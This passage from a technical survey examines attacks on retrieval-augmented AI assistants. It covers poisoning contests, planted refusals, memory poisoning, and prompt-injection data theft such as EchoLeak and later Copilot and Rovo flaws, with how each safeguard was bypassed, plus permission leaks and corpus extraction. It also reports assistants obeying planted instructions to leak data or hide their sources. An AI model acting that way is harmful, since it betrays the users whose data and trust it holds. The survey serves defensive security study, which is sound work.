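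This kind of manipulation is hard to define as well as to detect. Every altered article may contain only true statements and defensible opinions, and its author could have written it that way originally. The attacker changes which views the model reads. Companies do something similar when they adapt their web pages to rank well in search engines. Testing the model cannot settle where legitimate promotion ends, because that is a question of policy.

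### When several attackers compete

A question worth manipulating is likely to interest more than one attacker. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of rival political parties before an election and makers of competing games consoles. Its benchmark, PoisonArena, lets two to seven attackers target the same question, each with a different false answer. One of the seven attack methods comes from *GASLITEing the Retrieval*.

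| Attack method | Success alone | Success against competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever known to the attacker | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% |

The two methods not in the table, ContentPoison and GARAG, fell below 1%. The benchmark also gives each method a strength *θ*, estimated from many rounds of competition with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of their matches. The probability that method *i* beats method *j* is

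$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE has a strength of 1.69 and the better version of PoisonedRAG has a strength of 0.11, so GASLITE should win about 83% of the time when the two compete. When each attack was used alone, their success rates differed by only three percentage points.

Most of the losses occur during retrieval. Nearly all of PoisonedRAG's passages reached the context window when it was the only attack, but few did when it competed with other attacks, because the rivals' passages were even closer to the question. GASLITE's passages almost always reached it. GASLITE optimises its passages using the embedding model's internal calculations, which an attacker can do only if that model is public or has leaked.

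Competition between attackers does little to protect the person asking. If four attackers each succeed 20% of the time with a different false answer, and only one can win each time, four answers in five are false. PoisonArena measures which attacker prevails, and each attacker's success rate can be low even when the total share of false answers is high. An honest publisher whose page competes with several optimised ones is in the same position as the weaker attackers.

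Public AI search is the most likely place for such contests, since anyone can publish a web page and commercial questions attract many interested parties. Wikipedia is also open to editing, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. But the success rates above come from fixed collections and from search systems that the researchers ran themselves. A public search engine also considers factors such as links and site reputation, removes spam, and constantly updates its index. These measures can make an attack harder, but the attacker can see the answers and revise the page until they change. The laboratory rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many public answers someone has manipulated.

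### Passages that cause refusals

An attacker who wants to block an answer must meet the same two conditions, except that *a*\* is now a refusal. Xu and colleagues list two such attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG, which plant documents that make the model decline to answer. The attacker can target one question or all future questions about a person, company or subject. Blocking an answer takes less knowledge than spreading a false one, since the attacker needs neither the correct answer nor a believable alternative.

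A false statement can also cause a refusal. In the train fare example, the developer instructs the model to say so if the passages do not contain the answer, which is a sensible precaution against invented answers. If a planted passage states that the company has withdrawn its travel rules and will publish new ones later, the model may follow the developer's instruction and still mislead the employee by replying that there is currently no deadline.

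Refusals attract less suspicion than wrong answers because they are already common. In the clean corpus of De Stefano and colleagues, for about 14% of the questions, the model replied that it could not answer or did not know, although the corpus contained a document with the answer. If an attack raised this share for one subject, the operator would have to compare refusal rates by subject to notice it. A wrong deadline, by contrast, will eventually lead to a rejected claim and a complaint.

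Planted refusals may be less likely to stop some of the latest models from answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly reacted to the refusals in *Search Engines Never Say No*, although those were justified and came from the search tool, not from planted passages. As a result, they answered questions for which they had no evidence, so models that resist false refusals may also give more unsupported answers.

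### Memories that later return as documents

Many assistants keep notes about earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. The assistant stores a note such as "The user prefers trains to flights" and retrieves it when a later question is similar enough. The note then enters the context window as one more passage. Because the assistant writes to the corpus it retrieves from, anyone who can influence its notes can plant a passage without having access to the store.

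Suppose an employee asks the assistant to go through her mail and remember all deadlines. It reads the supplier's email and saves "Travel claims: ten days". When she asks about her train fare three months later, the search returns the note, even if the company has since found and deleted the email. The note doesn't name the supplier, and it looks like something the employee herself told the assistant.

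Such an attack has to meet an additional condition before the other two:

$$\Pr[\text{success}]=\Pr[\text{note saved}]\times\Pr[\text{note retrieved}\mid\text{saved}]\times\Pr[a^*\mid\text{retrieved}]$$

The extra factor lowers the probability for any single question. But the assistant has to save the note only once, and every later question on the subject gives the note another chance to take effect. If the assistant saves a false note for 5% of the users who receive an email, those users can keep getting wrong answers until someone deletes the note.

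Xu and colleagues name three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an AI agent's memory. These records influence what the agent later retrieves, plans or does, so an agent that stores its past solutions as examples for new tasks can repeat a bad one long after the conversation in which the attacker introduced it.

An assistant that can send messages may also add text to other people's corpora. In one of the email tests by Chang and colleagues, the planted email told the assistant to copy the instruction into the messages it sent. With the most effective version of the attack, GPT-4o did so in 18% of the trials and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 64%. Each copy arrives in another mailbox, where another assistant may retrieve it. To undo the damage, an operator has to know which notes and messages the assistant derived from which document, which is possible only if the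 software recorded the source when the assistant wrote them.

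## How does a retrieved instruction lead to stolen data?

An attacker who plants an instruction normally never sees the answer it affects, because that answer appears on the screen of the employee who asked the question. To steal data, the attacker has to make the assistant send it somewhere else. Willison names three ingredients that make this possible, and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

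- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which includes any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that can carry data

An assistant that searches a mailbox can read both confidential messages and messages from strangers. Whether a planted email can lead to theft then depends on whether the assistant can also send data out. If it can't, an injected instruction can still distort the answer, but a confidential price in that answer appears only on the employee's screen.

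### How a link or an image carries data

An assistant that can send emails can send data to an outsider. One that only displays answers may also leak data, because a web address can contain text after the server's name, and the server can record every address that a browser requests from it. Suppose an assistant has retrieved a contract worth 380,000 euros, and its answer includes a link to a stranger's website with "380000" at the end of the address. If an employee clicks the link, the stranger can read the number in the server's log.

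An image address can carry the same number without a click, because the browser fetches the image as soon as the answer appears. The employee may notice only a broken picture. The model only writes text in this example, so an operator can't rule out theft just because the model has no tools for sending messages. Some assistants can also open web pages themselves, in which case the request comes from the assistant's servers instead of the browser but still delivers the address and the number in it.

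This weakness has been public since 2023. Security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it, after he reported it in Bing Chat, and that the makers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and many other products later fixed it too. Willison lists 14 cases of data theft by prompt injection that researchers reported between April 2023 and February 2025, in products such as Slack, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

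Vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the system. The injected instructions could still reach the model, and it might still obey them. Rehberger thinks this route is the only ingredient a vendor can realistically control, because nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an instruction, whereas ordinary code can refuse to load an image. Willison adds that vendors can't protect users who connect tools from several sources, since the combination may have all three ingredients even if no single tool does.

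### How EchoLeak worked

EchoLeak is a chain of flaws that Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked. The attacker has no account with the targeted company and cannot use its Copilot, but can send an email to an employee. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

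Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, such as one about parental leave. Copilot searches the mailbox along with the company's files, and a chunk of the outsider's email enters the context window beside internal documents. In the email, the outsider instructs the reader to pick out the most sensitive information available. Copilot follows the instruction and writes this information into the address of an image. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the data outside the company. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim doesn't have to do anything unusual, but the attack still requires someone to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email.

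To make Copilot more likely to retrieve their email, Aim Labs wrote a long one that covered several common personnel topics, so that its chunks would match many different questions. The researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot uses, so they could not optimise the text for it as Chang and colleagues did in their experiments. Even so, Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no rate.

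Microsoft had safeguards at several points, and the attack got past all of them.

| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email was worded like a request to its human recipient |
| Copilot writes the answer | A filter that removes outside links and images | It did not recognise every way of writing them |
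| The browser displays the answer | A list of servers from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch content from other servers |
| The employee reads the answer | References to the sources Copilot used | Copilot obeyed an instruction not to mention the email |

The classifier's task was the hardest, because Aim Labs' email never mentioned an AI system and looked like the requests to compile information that companies constantly receive. The link filter and the list of permitted servers are ordinary code, which Microsoft could correct once it knew about the gaps.

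*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, concludes that companies need several layers of defence. Layers help, but multiplying their miss rates can exaggerate how much. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Aim Labs, however, looked for a gap in each safeguard and combined the gaps in one attack, rather than sending attacks at random. A filter that misses a certain kind of link misses it every time, so multiplying the miss rates no longer works.

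The attack could take anything in Copilot's context window, including the earlier conversation and the files Copilot had retrieved. Access permissions did not prevent this, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes Aim Labs as noting that those files can still be sensitive.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that outside text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025) replied that the pattern was not new and did not need its own term. The cause is indeed the familiar mixing of trusted and untrusted text. But the term describes something a detector could look for, an email that refers to information beyond its own contents.

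### What the records confirm about EchoLeak

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairing it in April and finished in May. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June.

Aim Security sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in making them look serious, but the official record supports its main claim. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores are based on an attack that needs no account and no action by the victim. They differ mainly on whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable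 component.

The record does not support the claim by Ravia of Aim Labs that the result was a "complete compromise" of the integrity of Copilot's data. Both scores list a high loss of confidentiality, but Microsoft's lists a low effect on integrity, and the database's lists none.

Aim's own texts are also inconsistent about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. In its Q&A page *EchoLeak*, Aim Security writes that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options. This would explain the contradiction if the setting did not exist when Aim Labs ran its tests.

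Willison's list includes thefts of this type from before EchoLeak. Ravia claims only that EchoLeak avoided the limits of earlier demonstrations, in which the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or the attacker could take only certain data. Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were "largely considered theoretical" before EchoLeak, which is hard to reconcile with two years of reported flaws in commercial products.

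### Later cases

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in several other assistants and again in Copilot. In three of the six cases below, the instruction came from a link the user clicked, not from a retrieved document.

| Case | How the instruction entered | What it could reach | How data left | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini, January 2026 | A calendar invitation | Private meetings | A new calendar event that the attacker could often see | Fixed after the researchers reported it |
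| Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-24299), March 2026 | A shared document | Emails and other data open to the user | A file that the browser loaded for a preview | Fixed 5 March 2026 |
| SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-42824), June 2026 | A link | Emails, calendar entries and indexed files | An image request that Bing passed on | Fixed by 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch in Microsoft's consumer Copilot (CVE-2026-24301), August 2026 | A link | Connected mail, files and calendars | Copilot's function for opening web pages | Fixed 18 August 2026 |
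| RovoBlast in Atlassian Rovo, August 2026 | A link | Jira, Confluence and SharePoint | Rovo's browsing agent | Fixed before publication |
| Second Rovo flaw, August 2026 | An uploaded file | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Rovo's tool for opening web addresses | Still open at publication, according to its discoverers |

The Gemini case shows that data can leave without any request to an outside website. According to The Hacker News, Miggo Security hid an instruction in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about her schedule, Gemini read the invitation, wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event, and gave her a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the sender of the invitation could see the new event.

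Willison describes a similar demonstration against Atlassian, which makes project management and support software. An outsider submitted a support ticket, an employee used an AI tool to process it, and the tool wrote internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. A filter for outside links would not have stopped either attack, because an assistant can leak data by writing it anywhere an attacker can read.

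Rehberger's case shows how a new feature can reopen a route that a vendor has closed. In autumn 2025, a few months after the EchoLeak fix, he noticed that Copilot could display previews of web pages inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images but loaded some other kinds of files from outside servers. In his demonstration, the user opened a shared Word document and typed only a greeting. Copilot followed an instruction in the document, searched the mailbox for a particular email, and displayed a preview that sent the email's contents to Rehberger's server. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity.

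This attack could reach more data than EchoLeak reportedly could, because the instruction made Copilot search for data that was not yet in the context window. If an assistant can run its own searches, the attacker can potentially obtain anything the user is allowed to open. Rehberger also found that the list of permitted servers varied between the sites where Copilot runs, so a route that Microsoft had blocked in one product could be open in another.

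Rehberger then combined the leak with Copilot's memory. A document about Albert Einstein caused Copilot to save a note, which made it leak any password the user entered in later conversations. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025. According to Rehberger, Microsoft's documentation still stated in April 2026 that the audit log does not record changes to memory, which would make it hard for a company to find out which users have such a note.

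The second flaw in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, exposed data even when an organisation had turned off web search, because that setting disabled the search but not the tool for opening results. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes the attack. The user uploads a guide with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then adds the contents of tickets and internal documents to a web address and opens it. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and published its account more than two months later, when Atlassian had stopped responding and the attack still worked.

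### When the instruction arrives through a link

SearchLeak began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a query written by the attacker. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Copilot ran the query as soon as the victim clicked. The application passed the attacker's text to the model as the user's own question, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from retrieved text would have followed it.

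After that, the attack resembled EchoLeak. Copilot searched the victim's data and put a piece of it into the address of an image. A safeguard was supposed to make such images harmless, but it acted only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image. The page's list of permitted servers included Bing, which would fetch an image from any address. This was the same kind of gap that the Teams service had created in EchoLeak a year earlier.

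The company Varonis discovered SearchLeak. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) confirms the flaw and rates it critical on Microsoft's own scale, but only 6.5 on the standard one. Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak requires the victim to click. Varonis had already shown a similar attack, Reprompt, against the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and fixed it in January 2026.

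CoSnitch, which Varonis also found, affected the consumer version too. A link started a query that searched the services a user had connected, such as Gmail and Google Drive. Copilot then leaked the results by opening a web address that contained them. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the researchers asked Copilot why such a query could not run automatically, and its explanations mentioned the undocumented setting that made the attack work.

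Varonis counts another flaw as part of CoSnitch, an indirect prompt injection that does not depend on the link. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save a note to its memory, and the note stayed there until the user deleted it.

Varonis presents CoSnitch as a way to steal data from enterprises, but Microsoft names the affected product as "Copilot Web", and according to a note by the United Nations University, the attack did not affect the enterprise version. Employees who connected work accounts to the consumer version could still have exposed company data. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 and credited three people with finding it, only one of them from Varonis. If the three found it independently, an attacker could plausibly have found it too.

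An attack on Atlassian's assistant Rovo followed the same pattern. One click made Rovo accept the attacker's instructions as trusted input, according to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo's own browsing agent sent the data out. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content with personal data, and that a single link was generally enough.

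Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, almost five to fix Rehberger's main finding and about eight to fix CoSnitch. Before Microsoft fixed each flaw, anyone else who discovered it could have exploited it.

### Has anyone used these attacks against real victims?

All of the cases above are demonstrations by researchers. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Three days after its publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the public record. In its advisories on SearchLeak and CoSnitch, Microsoft answers "No" when asked whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Neither report on Rovo contains evidence of an attack on a real organisation, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that this does not prove there were none.

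The weight these statements deserve depends on what the vendor could see. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so once it knew about a technique, it could in principle search its logs for signs of it. Victims are much less likely to notice. The EchoLeak attack included an instruction not to mention the malicious email, and the browser's request went to a legitimate Microsoft service. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an attack was never used. A vendor's report that it found no exploitation is stronger evidence if the vendor explains what it searched for, but Microsoft's advisories on SearchLeak and CoSnitch give only the answer "No".

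The demonstrations also don't show how often an attack would succeed. Ravia gives no success rate for EchoLeak, and Varonis gives none for CoSnitch. In tests by Chang and colleagues, malicious emails rarely made a single assistant send out secret keys but usually succeeded against several cooperating agents. A successful demonstration could therefore come from a system where the attack rarely works or from one where it usually does.

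Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The report is evidence of their intent, but it doesn't show that they have stolen data this way. Their interest makes it riskier for a company to assume that only researchers will look for the next security gap.

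## Does the assistant respect who may read which document?

EchoLeak could take data out of a company even though Copilot's permission check worked. Data can also leak without an attacker. A company assistant may serve thousands of people from one index, and cosine similarity doesn't take the user into account. Without a further check, a trainee who asks about bonuses gets the same chunks as the finance director would.

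Permissions normally belong to a file, and chunking separates the text from its file. The ingestion software therefore has to copy the permissions onto every chunk, for instance as a list of groups that may read it. When someone asks a question, ordinary code compares this list with the logged-in user's groups. The file attributes in OpenAI's vector stores can serve this purpose if the application sets the search filter from the login. If the model writes the filter as part of its search query, a user or a planted passage may get the model to change it.

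### Filtering before or after the search

Let *D* be all chunks in the index and *A*(*u*) those that user *u* may read. The software can remove forbidden chunks before the search ranks anything, or afterwards from the top *k*:

$$\text{early: } R_k(q,\,D\cap A(u))\qquad\qquad\text{late: } R_k(q,\,D)\cap A(u)$$

Suppose an employee asks "Will there be a bonus this year?" and the system retrieves five chunks.

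| Rank | Chunk | May the employee read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Board paper on cutting bonuses | No |
| 2 | Email between two directors | No |
| 3 | List of last year's bonuses by name | No |
| 4 | Handbook: who can receive a bonus | Yes |
| 5 | Draft budget | No |
| 6 | Intranet notice: bonus decision due in March | Yes |
| 7 | Payroll FAQ: when bonuses are paid | Yes |
| 8 | Handbook: bonuses for part-time staff | Yes |
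| 9 | Intranet notice: last year's bonus rules | Yes |

Late filtering leaves only chunk 4, while early filtering returns chunks 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, including the notice that comes closest to answering the question. Both keep the board paper out of the context window, as long as late filtering happens before context assembly, but late filtering makes the assistant less useful.

If a user may read a share *p* of the chunks near a question, late filtering leaves an average of *kp* of the *k* chunks retrieved. A developer can compensate by retrieving *k*/*p* chunks first. For *k* = 5, that is 25 chunks when *p* is 20% and 500 when it is 1%. The right number is hard to choose because *p* varies between users and is probably lowest for subjects such as pay and redundancies. Late filtering also lets one person's private files affect other people's answers. For example, five private notes about bonuses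 could take all five places, leaving other users with no chunks after filtering.

Early filtering avoids this, but an approximate search may then miss permitted chunks when most of their neighbours are forbidden. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested early filtering on three corpora, using labels such as the tenant (the customer or department that owns the data). With vector search alone, no forbidden item reached the context window for any test question.

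### Why an instruction to withhold is not access control

A developer might instead leave the board paper in the context window and tell the model not to reveal it to ordinary staff. The instruction makes disclosure less likely, but an employee may still get the information by asking for a translation, a summary, or advice on whether to budget for a bonus. Even the reply "I can't discuss the planned cut" reveals that a cut is planned.

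*Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examined such instructions and other simple defences, and found that they gave only limited protection. Summarising the retrieved text reduced leakage when the attacker was looking for anything of interest, but could increase it when the attacker was after particular information, because a summary may preserve or emphasise the sensitive details. A higher similarity threshold also reduced leakage, but made the system much less useful.

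Software can remove sensitive details before the model reads a chunk. Bodea and colleagues point out that the right stage for removing them depends on what the search needs. A hospital may need patients' names in the index to find the right record, in which case the software can delete them only after retrieval.

Research has paid little attention to permissions. Xu and colleagues count 19 defence studies under access control and privacy, but describe only two, AC-RAG and Thornton's, as enforcing authorisation. Most of the others add statistical noise, encrypt the search or change where the data is stored. Researchers may regard permission checks as routine engineering, but many of the failures occur in such engineering.

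### Outdated permissions and deleted files

A copied permission list is correct only at the time of copying. If a manager removes a trainee from a group at noon and the index updates at midnight, the trainee can question the assistant about the group's files for another twelve hours. The application can prevent this by checking permissions in the original system for each chunk that remains after early filtering. With five chunks, this adds at most five checks per question. A newly granted permission would still take effect only after the next index update, but that delay doesn't expose any files.

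Deleted text can also stay in the index. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured how long deleted text kept affecting answers in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers deleted either a whole document or only the relevant text in it, then repeated the same question until the answer changed.

| What they deleted | Fake report | Genuine document |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
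| Only the relevant text | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

During this time the assistant could cite a deleted document, with a dead link as the source. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that accidentally sharing a confidential file can have the same effect. Even if the owner withdraws access before anyone opens the file, the index may already contain its text. However, they timed only deletions and did not measure how long Copilot ignored a withdrawn permission. Their figures also date from 2024, and Microsoft now states that changes to indexed documents take effect immediately.

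The three-minute delay gives an attacker little time, but it results from a design choice that other systems share. They search an existing index because that is faster than checking every document for changes at each question. RoyChowdhury and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for public documents or for answers used only as non-binding advice.

### Summaries, stored answers and shared indexes

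A text that combines several documents needs the restrictions of all of them. If *s* is a summary of documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the people who may read it are

$$\mathrm{readers}(s)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{readers}(d_i)$$

Suppose the finance director asks for an overview of staff costs, and the assistant draws on the handbook and the board paper. She saves the answer in a shared folder, where the new file takes on the folder's permissions. The filter follows those permissions, so it will let every employee read a summary of the board paper. The strict rule would prevent this, but it is awkward because a summary of fifty documents may have only one permitted reader.

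If an assistant stores answers to save computation and looks them up by the question alone, a trainee who repeats the director's question receives the director's answer, even if it draws on documents the trainee may not read. The lookup must also take the user's permissions into account.

Software companies often store many customers' data in one index and separate it by a tenant label. A single function that omits the filter on that label can expose every customer's documents. Separate indexes make this error less likely, but they cost more to run. The labels also need protection. Thornton assumes that the system assigns them during ingestion, because an uploader who could choose a label could defeat the filter.

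### When retrieval continues after the check

Some assistants combine vector search with a knowledge graph, a network that links documents to the people, products and companies they mention. The vector search finds the first chunks, and the software then looks up the names in them and follows links in the graph to related material. This helps answer questions that draw on several documents, but the later steps can reach documents that the filter on the vector search would have excluded.

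In Thornton's example, an engineer at the fictional company Acme asks which infrastructure a login service depends on. The search returns Acme documents that she is allowed to read. From the login service, the software follows a link to CloudCorp, a supplier that other tenants also use, and from there to another tenant's confidential reports on security incidents. These reports enter her context window even though she did nothing unusual.

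Thornton calls the probability of such a result Retrieval Pivot Risk. For a user *u*, with *S*ₖ(*q*) as everything that enters the context window for question *q*, it is

$$\mathrm{RPR}(u)=\Pr_{q}\bigl[\exists\,x\in S_k(q):\ x\notin A(u)\bigr]$$

| Corpus | Size | Questions that brought in a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic company documents, four tenants | 1,000 documents | 95% |
| Enron emails, five departments | 50,000 emails | 69.5% |
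| US companies' annual reports, four sectors | 887 sections | 8.5% |

Nobody had planted anything in these corpora. For the synthetic one, Thornton reports 160 to 194 times as much leakage as with vector search alone. Vector search leaked nothing, so he divided by 0.1 instead of 0. The ratio therefore means that, for each question, 16 to 19 of the roughly 110 items in the context window were ones the user wasn't allowed to read.

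The percentages depend heavily on how many names the documents share. Thornton built 15 shared names into the synthetic documents, which helps explain the 95%. The annual reports are public, so the 8.5% measures crossings of an artificial boundary, not leaks of real secrets. He measured what entered the context window and didn't check whether a model repeated it.

When the software repeated the permission check at every link it followed, no forbidden item reached the context window in any of the three corpora, even with planted documents or with up to 5% of the labels wrong. Every step that adds text after the first search, such as opening a file that a retrieved document links to, should include the same check.

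### Copilot and emails labelled confidential

A company can also forbid its assistant to use documents that the user is allowed to open. With Copilot, it can do this for emails by labelling them confidential and setting a data loss prevention policy, which restricts where sensitive content may go. From 21 January 2026, a coding error caused Copilot Chat to summarise such emails anyway, according to Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*. The error affected emails in the Drafts and Sent Items folders, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*.

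Microsoft told Fox News that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because the emails were the user's own. A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support page of NHS England, part of the public health service. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) relays a BBC report in which the NHS said that only the people who wrote the emails could access them and that no patient data had been exposed.

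On this account, the authorisation checks worked, but the additional rule about what the assistant may process failed. Microsoft maintains that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with its admission that Copilot returned content it should have excluded. The exclusion matters even for a user's own mail. Once a confidential email is in the context window, an attacker can try to extract it with a planted instruction, and the user can paste a summary into a document that lacks the label.

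Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and later said that a corrected configuration had reached business customers worldwide. It did not disclose how many organisations the fault had affected.

### Files that too many people may open

A permission filter can work correctly and still show an employee the redundancy plan if someone once shared the plan with the whole company. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry this includes too much. The video that prompted the article is a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns that her job may end in February.

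People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* lists outdated sharing settings, public links and excessive group permissions as the usual causes of such exposure. Before semantic search, these errors often did little harm because an employee had to know a file existed or come across it by chance. Now a question about next year's goals can be enough to retrieve it.

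An administrator can tell oversharing from a broken filter by checking whether the employee could open the file without the assistant. If she could, the file's permissions are too broad, and its owner has to correct them. If she couldn't, the assistant's filter has failed and has to be repaired.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, says it has seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access. He gives no figures, and Zenity sells protection against this. He compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole, and recommends that companies focus on detecting disclosures and reacting quickly. Monitoring can help a company that can't review millions of files before it introduces an assistant. But it may detect a disclosure only after an employee has read the document, so it can't replace correcting the permissions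 of the most sensitive folders first.

### The confused deputy

A permission filter checks whether the user may read a document, but not whether the document's author should be able to influence what the assistant does with other documents. If the model follows an instruction in a retrieved document, as in EchoLeak, it uses the user's access rights to serve the author, which makes it a confused deputy.

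RoyChowdhury and colleagues studied the same problem inside a company, where the attacker is an employee who can share a file. In their scenario, a saleswoman wants to mislead a sales director about a jacket's sales. When she shared a report with false figures, Copilot presented both her report and the genuine one, with links, so the director could see the contradiction.

When she added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, Copilot gave only the false figures. Another added sentence made it omit the source, and a third, which declared the content confidential, made it refuse to answer, although the genuine report was still available. The saleswoman did not need permission to edit or delete the genuine report, because she could make Copilot leave it out of the director's answer.

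The change took between 74 and 406 seconds to affect the figures, depending on how many genuine and fake documents the corpus contained. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report no success rates, and their 2024 tests can't show how Copilot behaves now. Their point about insiders is less likely to be out of date, because a filter against outside senders doesn't block a colleague's file, and the director is allowed to read that file.

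Oversharing increases the damage that a confused deputy can do. If an employee's account can open 200,000 files but her work requires only 2,000, an instruction that takes control of her assistant can reach all 200,000.

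## What can be recovered by questioning the assistant or reading its vectors?

A permission filter controls which documents a user can reach, but not how much of them the user copies. For example, a software company may let customers question an assistant about its support records but not want a competitor to copy the whole collection. The competitor could try to extract the records by asking questions, or to reconstruct the text from a stolen copy of the vectors.

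### Copying text through questions

An extraction attack has to make the search return text the attacker hasn't seen and make the model reproduce it. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote each question in two parts, one for each purpose. They tested 250 questions at a time on 200,000 medical dialogues and on 500,000 Enron emails, with two documents retrieved per question.

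With random web text as the search part, 116 of the 250 questions made GPT-3.5-turbo repeat at least 20 tokens from the emails. The answers included 208 different texts that closely resembled stored emails. That is about 0.04% of the corpus, but even a small share can contain a lot of sensitive data. When the researchers instead looked for particular kinds of information, they obtained 148 dialogues about chosen diseases and 205 pieces of personal information from the emails.

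In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users had set up with their own files. All 25 leaked stored text after at most two questions. In a further test, 100 questions recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). The attacker therefore got at least as much text per question from the larger collection.

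These results date from early 2024, and OpenAI may have changed its product since. The study also found that larger models copied retrieved text more accurately, so better models alone did not solve the problem.

### Covering an unknown corpus

Random questions soon retrieve the same documents, so later attacks use earlier answers to choose new questions. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated this with a freely available language model and tried to maximise the estimated coverage of the corpus. IKEA, an attack from 2025, uses ordinary-looking questions about the corpus's subject. It returns to topics that produced useful answers and drops the others. Because it never asks for copies of the documents, it mostly collects paraphrases.

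RAGCrawler, which Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Connect the Dots*, draws a map of what it has learned. Suppose the answers of a support assistant have named the repair for two software faults but not for a third. The program notices the gap and asks about the third repair. Yao and colleagues measure success by coverage, the share of the corpus that the search has returned at least once. For questions *q*₁ to *q*_B and a corpus *D*, it is

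$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\bigl|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B}R_k(q_t,D)\bigr|}{|D|}$$

The RAGCrawler paper proves that an attacker who always asks the question with the largest expected gain in coverage achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of questions. A real attacker can't calculate this gain without seeing the corpus. RAGCrawler estimates it from the growth of its map, so the guarantee applies to an ideal version of the attack.

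The table gives average coverage across four language models after 1,000 questions. The last column is for Llama 3.1 8B alone. RAGThief is an older attack that continues from the text it has already extracted.

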